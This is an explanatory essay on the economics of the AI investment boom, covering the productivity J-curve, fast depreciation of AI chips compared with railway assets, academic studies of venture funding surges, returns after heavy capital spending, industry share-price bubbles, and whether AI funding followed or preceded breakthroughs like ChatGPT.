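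Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson offer a different explanation, which they call the productivity J-curve. A company that adopts a major technology also has to retrain people and redesign its work. These efforts are investments, but accountants mostly record them as ordinary expenses.

Suppose a company with 100 workers produces $10 million of goods a year. It moves ten of them to reorganizing the business around AI, and its output falls to $9 million. Measured productivity drops by 10%, even though the ten workers are creating something valuable. Two years later the ten return to their old jobs, and the reorganized company produces $12 million a year. Productivity appears to have risen by a third from its low point. The statistics understated productivity growth at first and overstated it later because they never counted the reorganization as an investment.

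The effect may be large. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) reports that when Brynjolfsson and his colleagues counted these hidden investments, they found that US productivity in 2017 was 15.9% higher than official figures showed. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites some evidence for AI itself, from Census Bureau data in which companies that adopted AI for industrial uses had disruptions at first and, in most cases, improvements later.

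*The AI Transformation Gap Index* goes too far in calling the J-curve the "definitive answer" to why AI has not yet paid off. A technology that never works would produce the same dip, since companies would spend just as much trying to make it work. Because the dip would appear in either case, weak productivity figures are poor evidence against AI and can't be evidence for it. The J-curve is also a reason to track how much customers spend on reorganizing their work, since data centers are only the visible part of the investment. If customers aren't reorganizing, more chips will not make the gains arrive sooner.

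### What is different about AI

AI already has paying customers. Warren and Gildea say that past busts came after companies built ahead of demand, and estimate that revenue from AI infrastructure covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centers now in service. This measure is more favorable than one that compares AI users' spending with everything the hyperscalers have bought, because it leaves out unfinished data centers and includes what AI developers spend on computing. Revenue would have to grow by 64% a year to cover the cost of the data centers that companies have committed to for the next two years.

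Strong revenue in 1845 gave British railways little protection against a later decline. They took in £3,280 per mile in 1844 and £3,470 in 1845, when the rush to propose new lines peaked. By 1850, after the new lines had opened, revenue had fallen to £2,080 per mile.

The bigger difference is how quickly the equipment loses value. Suppose the computing equipment, about two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus, loses a quarter of its value each year, while the buildings and power supply last 25 years. Every $100 spent would then be worth about $42 after five years and $24 after ten, with most of the remaining $24 in the buildings and power supply. The same $100 spent on a railway structure that lasts 50 years would still be worth $80 after ten.

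The buyers of bankrupt railroads and fiber networks got assets that they could use for decades, so the economy could benefit even if demand arrived late. AI chips need replacing much sooner. If AI takes as long as electricity did to raise productivity, companies will have to buy replacement chips about ten times before the main gains arrive. Sites, power connections, software and trained engineers would last longer, but they account for less of the spending.

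Short-lived equipment has an advantage for investors because a glut could clear fairly quickly. If companies stopped buying chips, depreciation at 25% a year would halve the value of the existing stock in about two and a half years. British railway shares never again fell as low as they did in 1849, but the surplus track stayed in service and kept competing for the same passengers.

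## What statistical studies of funding surges have found

Historical booms are a small and uneven sample, so economists have also studied thousands of start-ups and listed companies, and every US industry that had a steep rise in share prices during a period of several decades. Most of this work concerns patents, business failures and investors' returns. It suggests that extra money produces more inventions, but also higher prices and often disappointing returns.

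The main difficulty is telling whether funding causes what follows it. Suppose a laboratory discovers a better battery. Investors put money into battery start-ups, and a year later the start-ups file a lot of patents. Funding rose first, but the discovery led to both the funding and the patents, and inventors might have filed many of the patents without the extra money. To isolate the effect of funding, researchers need a change in funding that is unrelated to the quality of the ideas.

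### Venture capital and patents

In 1979, the US Department of Labor made it easier for pension funds to invest in venture capital. The department was not responding to any particular invention, and the new money should have most helped the industries that already relied on venture capital. If patenting then rose most in those industries, the new money is a likely cause.

*Assessing the Contribution of Venture Capital to Innovation* (Kortum and Lerner, 2000) used this rule change in a study of 20 American industries over three decades. Kortum and Lerner found that industries filed significantly more patents when venture capital activity increased. From 1983 to 1992, venture capital averaged less than 3% of what companies spent on research and development, but they estimate that it may have accounted for 8% of industrial innovations. They concluded that a dollar of venture capital was "about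 three times more potent" in stimulating patents than a dollar of corporate research, as quoted by SSTI, an American organization that promotes regional innovation.

The two results are consistent. If companies spend $100 on research, venture funds add $3, and each venture dollar is as productive as $2.90 of corporate research, then venture capital supplies the equivalent of $8.70 out of $108.70, or 8%.

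Patents are an imperfect measure of invention. A start-up may file them to impress investors, while a large company may prefer to keep the same discovery secret. The estimate that a dollar of venture capital is worth three dollars of corporate research also may not hold for AI funding in 2026, because it comes from a time when venture capital was scarce and investors could presumably pick the most promising companies. By 2026 US venture funding was far more than 3% of corporate research spending, and AI developers were using much of it to rent computers.

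### Start-ups funded in busy periods

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, asked whether investors back worse companies when money is plentiful. They followed 12,285 US start-ups, which had received their first venture funding between 1985 and 2004, to the end of 2010. For each start-up, they counted how many others got their first funding in the same quarter.

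| | Busier quarters | Quieter quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Start-ups first funded per quarter | 213 | 95 |
| Share that failed | 32% | 18% |
| Share that sold shares to the public | 10% | 13% |
| Average value at the public offering | $376 million | $200 million |
| Patents from the first three years | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Citations per patent over three years | 8.4 | 5.5 |

The last three rows cover only start-ups that went public. Citations are references from later patents, so a frequently cited patent probably contains an idea that other inventors found useful.

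Investors' successes were rarer in busy periods, but they were also larger and more inventive. If investors had simply become careless, their successes should have been smaller too. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf conclude that investors take on riskier and more novel companies when money is plentiful. For example, the venture firm Sequoia invested $12.5 million in Google in early 1999, near the height of the dot-com boom, when Yahoo and AltaVista already dominated internet search. By 2005 the stake was worth $4 billion.

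The finding on failure depends a good deal on the dot-com boom. After allowing for industry, period and the start-up's characteristics, moving from a fairly quiet quarter for funding to a fairly busy one raises the chance of failure from 20% to 35%. Leaving out start-ups funded from 1998 to 2000 cuts this effect by more than half, but leaves the effect on the value of successful companies about the same.

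That second effect is smaller than the table suggests, because some of the companies went public when share prices were generally higher. Among companies that went public in the same year, a 10% increase in the number of start-ups funded goes with a 2.1% higher value. On that estimate, going from 95 start-ups a quarter to 213 raises the value by about 19%, rather than the 88% in the table. That gain doesn't quite make up for the smaller share of companies that go public. This rough calculation ignores acquisitions, but it suggests that results from busy periods are more extreme without being clearly better on average.

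Risky new technologies might attract the money in the first place, as in the battery example. To check, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf looked only at the part of venture activity that they could predict from money raised five to eight quarters earlier by buyout funds, which borrow heavily to buy established companies. Pension funds and university endowments often decide how much to put into private equity as a whole, so venture funds tend to receive more when buyout funds do, even if start-ups' ideas are no better than before. With this restriction, the effects became larger. *Startup Investment*, an article from Smith School of Business, quotes the conclusion that "money can change innovation and innovation outcomes".

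Statistical studies of funding surges suggest that investors are more willing to experiment when they expect other investors to pay for the next round. The evidence is good but not conclusive, because general optimism about the economy could both help buyout funds raise money and lead founders to attempt riskier projects two years later. In that case, the money would not be the cause of the riskier projects.

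The same investors changed what they backed as the market heated up, so an influx of newcomers cannot explain the whole pattern. Investors who had made at least five investments in the previous two years had larger successes in busy periods. Less experienced investors had about as many failures, but their successes were not clearly larger.

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf counted start-ups rather than dollars, so their results need care when applied to AI. Stanford HAI counted 3,499 newly funded AI companies in 2025, 71% more than in 2024. If the old relationship held, an increase that large would raise a start-up's chance of failure by about 7 percentage points, or 3 points using the estimate without the dot-com years. It should also bring more unusual ideas to market. But most of the dollars in 2026 went to a few companies, including $122 billion to OpenAI in one round. Such concentrated funding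 gives much less reason to expect a burst of new inventions than the same money spread over thousands of start-ups, because it pays for fewer separate experiments.

### Prices and investors' returns

More money can also make the same companies more expensive. Suppose investors have $100 million to spend on ten start-ups, each selling a fifth of its shares. They pay $10 million for each stake, which values each company at $50 million. If the investors' clients give them another $100 million and no new start-ups appear, the price of each stake rises to $20 million and each company's valuation to $100 million, although nothing about the companies has changed.

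Gompers and Lerner (2000), in *Money chasing deals?*, found that when venture funds received more money, they paid higher valuations for new investments, even after allowing for the companies' characteristics and for share prices on public markets. The result also held when they compared changes in funding with changes in valuations, which reduces the risk of mistaking a shared upward trend for a causal link. They used buyout funds as a further check, as Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf later did. The effect was greatest in the states with the most venture capital activity. Companies funded at higher valuations were not noticeably more likely to succeed.

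Part of any rise in valuations reflects how much money investors had to place, which weakens the case for treating record AI valuations as a forecast. Stanford HAI's figures do not show how large that part is. They show that private AI investment rose 127.5% in 2025, with 56% more deals of known size and a 46% larger average deal. The larger deals could reflect higher prices, companies selling larger stakes, or a shift toward bigger companies.

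Heavy spending by established companies has also tended to disappoint shareholders. Titman, Wei and Xie (2003), in *Capital Investments and Stock Returns*, studied US listed companies outside finance, about 1,600 a year on average, with share returns from 1973 to 1996. For each company they calculated

abnormal investment = (capex ÷ sales last year) / (average of capex ÷ sales in the three years before) − 1

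A company that usually spends $10 on capex for every $100 of sales, and then spends $15, scores 0.5. Each year the study ranked companies by this score and compared the share returns of the highest 40% with those of the lowest 40%. It adjusted the returns for company size, recent share performance and share price relative to the company's accounting value.

Shares in the heavy investors did worse by about 2% a year for five years, a total of roughly 10%. Titman and his colleagues blame managers who build empires at shareholders' expense, and investors who are slow to notice. Two findings support this explanation:

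- The gap was about 2.7% a year among companies with high cash flow, whose managers could spend freely, and 0.9% among those with low cash flow. It was also larger among companies with little debt. The difference between the two cash flow groups is only marginally significant, however.
- Nearly a quarter of the first-year gap appeared in the 12 trading days around quarterly earnings announcements, about 5% of the trading year. Investors therefore seem to have been surprised by the results.

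A more benign explanation is that a company whose investors accept a low return can afford more projects, so it invests heavily and then earns the low return those investors expected. That may explain some of the gap, but not why earnings announcements surprise investors.

The gap disappeared between 1984 and 1989, when companies that invested heavily did slightly better than the others. Titman and his colleagues attribute this to a wave of hostile takeovers, in which outsiders bought badly run companies and forced managers to stop wasting money. This explanation is plausible, but they chose the dates partly by looking at the returns, and the six consecutive years are only one episode.

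The hyperscalers entered the AI boom with high cash flow and modest debt, like the companies in the study whose shareholders fared worst. But a shortfall of 2% a year is small compared with the usual swings in technology shares. The study also compares companies with one another, so it cannot show what happens to the economy when a whole industry invests heavily at once.

### Steep rises in share prices

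In *Bubbles for Fama*, Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018) tested whether anyone can identify bubbles in advance, which the Nobel-winning economist Eugene Fama doubts. They looked for every US industry since 1928 whose shares had at least doubled in two years and beaten the rest of the market by at least 100 percentage points. They found 40 cases and checked whether share prices fell by 40% or more at some point in the following two years.

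Prices crashed in 21 of the 40 cases. The average return over the two years was zero, about the same as for the market as a whole, so Fama was right that a steep rise does not predict unusually low returns. That average combines a 42% loss for the industries that crashed with a 46% gain for the rest.

The risk of a crash was higher after steeper rises. It was about 20% for industries that had beaten the market by 50 percentage points, 53% at 100 points, and 80% at 150 points. Data from other countries gave similar results, with 53 crashes in 107 cases.

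Even an investor who correctly predicted a crash would have struggled to profit from it, because prices in the 21 cases rose another 30% on average before peaking. In *If people talk about a bubble, it’s unlikely to crash soon*, Klement draws a similar lesson from a newer paper by Christian Stolborg and Robin Greenwood on American shares since 1980.

Greenwood and his colleagues also found that industries were more likely to crash if the rise had accelerated, if prices had become more volatile, if newer companies' shares had risen more than older companies' shares, and if companies had issued a lot of new shares. Sales growth did not help identify the American crashes, though it helped somewhat in other countries. Fast revenue growth at AI companies therefore gives their shareholders little protection. The huge SpaceX and Anthropic share offerings of 2026 look more like a warning sign, though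 two offerings don't amount to frequent share sales across an industry.

The 40 cases are less informative than they seem, because many belong to the same boom. For example, computer hardware, software and electronic equipment count as separate cases in 1999. By the dates in the study, the 21 crashes followed price rises in only eight short periods, and all 40 cases fall into about 16 such periods. If all 40 cases were independent, the true chance of a crash could plausibly be from 37% to 68%. With 16 independent cases, the range would be 28% to 77%. Greenwood and his colleagues acknowledge the problem and adjust their statistical tests for it.

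### Investment and national growth

The evidence that surges in investment lead to faster economic growth is much weaker. A researcher can compare thousands of start-ups, but there are fewer than 200 countries, and they differ in many ways besides how much they invest.

Some of the best evidence on venture capital comes from regions within the United States. Samila and Sorenson (2011), cited by Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, found that metropolitan areas gained new firms, jobs and income when the supply of venture capital increased. But a city can grow by attracting workers and companies from other cities, so the national gain could be smaller than the local gains.

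Economists have reached conflicting conclusions about capital spending. In 1991 J. Bradford De Long and Lawrence Summers compared countries between 1960 and 1985. They found that each extra 1% of GDP invested in machinery and equipment was associated with about a third of a percentage point more growth per year. Five years later, Magnus Blomström, Robert Lipsey and Mario Zejan found that faster growth came before higher investment, and found no evidence that higher investment came before faster growth. Companies in a growing economy expect more customers and therefore buy more machines, so investment and growth would move together even if the machines added little to growth.

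Even the more favorable estimate implies far less than transformative growth. Furman calculates that extra American spending on data centers had reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. If each extra 1% of GDP raises annual growth by a third of a percentage point, that spending would raise it by about 0.4 points. Raising growth from 2% to 5% would take extra spending of about 9% of GDP every year.

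These comparisons are limited because they mostly concern ordinary machines. De Long and Summers measured what countries gained from equipment such as looms, tractors and telephone exchanges, none of which could do research. Neither study examines a surge of spending on one new technology, which would be the most useful evidence for forecasting from AI investment.

### Whether AI funding came before the progress

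The AI funding figures can be used to test whether venture investors see technical progress coming or react to it. Funding should rise before a breakthrough in the first case and afterwards in the second. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and GPT-4 in March 2023.

| Year | Private AI investment, Stanford HAI | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $73.8 billion | n/a |
| 2021 | $145.4 billion | +97% |
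| 2022 | $113.0 billion | −22% |
| 2023 | $104.3 billion | −8% |
| 2024 | $151.5 billion | +45% |
| 2025 | $344.7 billion | +128% |

Funding fell in 2022, which ended with the release of ChatGPT, and again in 2023, when GPT-4 came out. It then more than tripled in two years. The OECD series also fell, from $257.3 billion in 2021 to $123.6 billion in 2023, and recovered by 2025. This pattern suggests that investors reacted to progress.

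AI funding doubled in 2021, a year before ChatGPT, but funding for start-ups of every kind rose sharply that year, so the increase is weak evidence that investors anticipate advances in AI. AI's share of all venture capital is a better measure of what investors thought of AI, because low interest rates and pandemic spending affect AI and other companies alike. By the OECD's figures, that share was about 32% in 2021 and 30% in 2022, so investors were not shifting toward AI just before ChatGPT's release. By 2025 the share was 61%.

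Generative AI, the branch that produced ChatGPT, gives the clearest result. Venture funding for it was $2.8 billion in 2022, about 2% of the OECD's AI total. In 2023 it rose more than fivefold, to $15.3 billion, while AI funding as a whole was still low. These figures understate the funding because the category leaves out several of the largest developers, but the timing suggests that ChatGPT changed investors' minds.

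ChatGPT still depended on earlier funding. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and funding of that kind paid for the computing that the early models required. Google used its profits to pay for the work of its researchers who published the transformer, the design those models rely on, in 2017. A few well-informed backers did invest early, but their money was too small a share of total investment to noticeably affect it. The totals mostly reflect later investors, who needed to see a working product first.

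Once those investors arrived, their money probably did speed up progress, because developers used it to train larger models. Most likely, then, research leads to a product, the product attracts money, and the money pays for better products, which attract more money. Funding is therefore both a result and a cause of progress, and neither always comes first.

Much of the fall in AI venture funding had nothing to do with AI, so it is a little like the rule change of 1979. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates sharply in 2022 and 2023, which made investors less willing to fund start-ups in general. AI venture funding fell by half, yet the leading models kept improving. This suggests that progress at the frontier did not depend much on total venture funding in the short run, partly because large companies supported the leading developers. But the damage from a funding slump could take years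 to appear if it consists mostly of start-ups that never got going.

There is also only one such cycle to study. If the timing of funding and breakthroughs were unrelated, and each were equally likely to come first, funding would follow the breakthrough half the time by chance. The probability of seeing that order by chance would fall to about 3% only if it occurred in all of five independent cases.

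The choice of breakthrough is another weakness, because there are so many releases that it is easy to find one that supports either view. A skeptic could start from GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model released in June 2020, and note that funding doubled the next year. Most investors were probably reacting to low interest rates, even though the timing also suggests a reaction to progress.

More detailed data would not solve this problem. Monthly figures would show more precisely when funding turned, but they would still describe the same cycle. Splitting AI into chatbots, robotics and drug discovery would produce more data series, but ChatGPT and interest rates affected all of them, much as the dot-com boom affected several of the industries that Greenwood and his colleagues counted separately.
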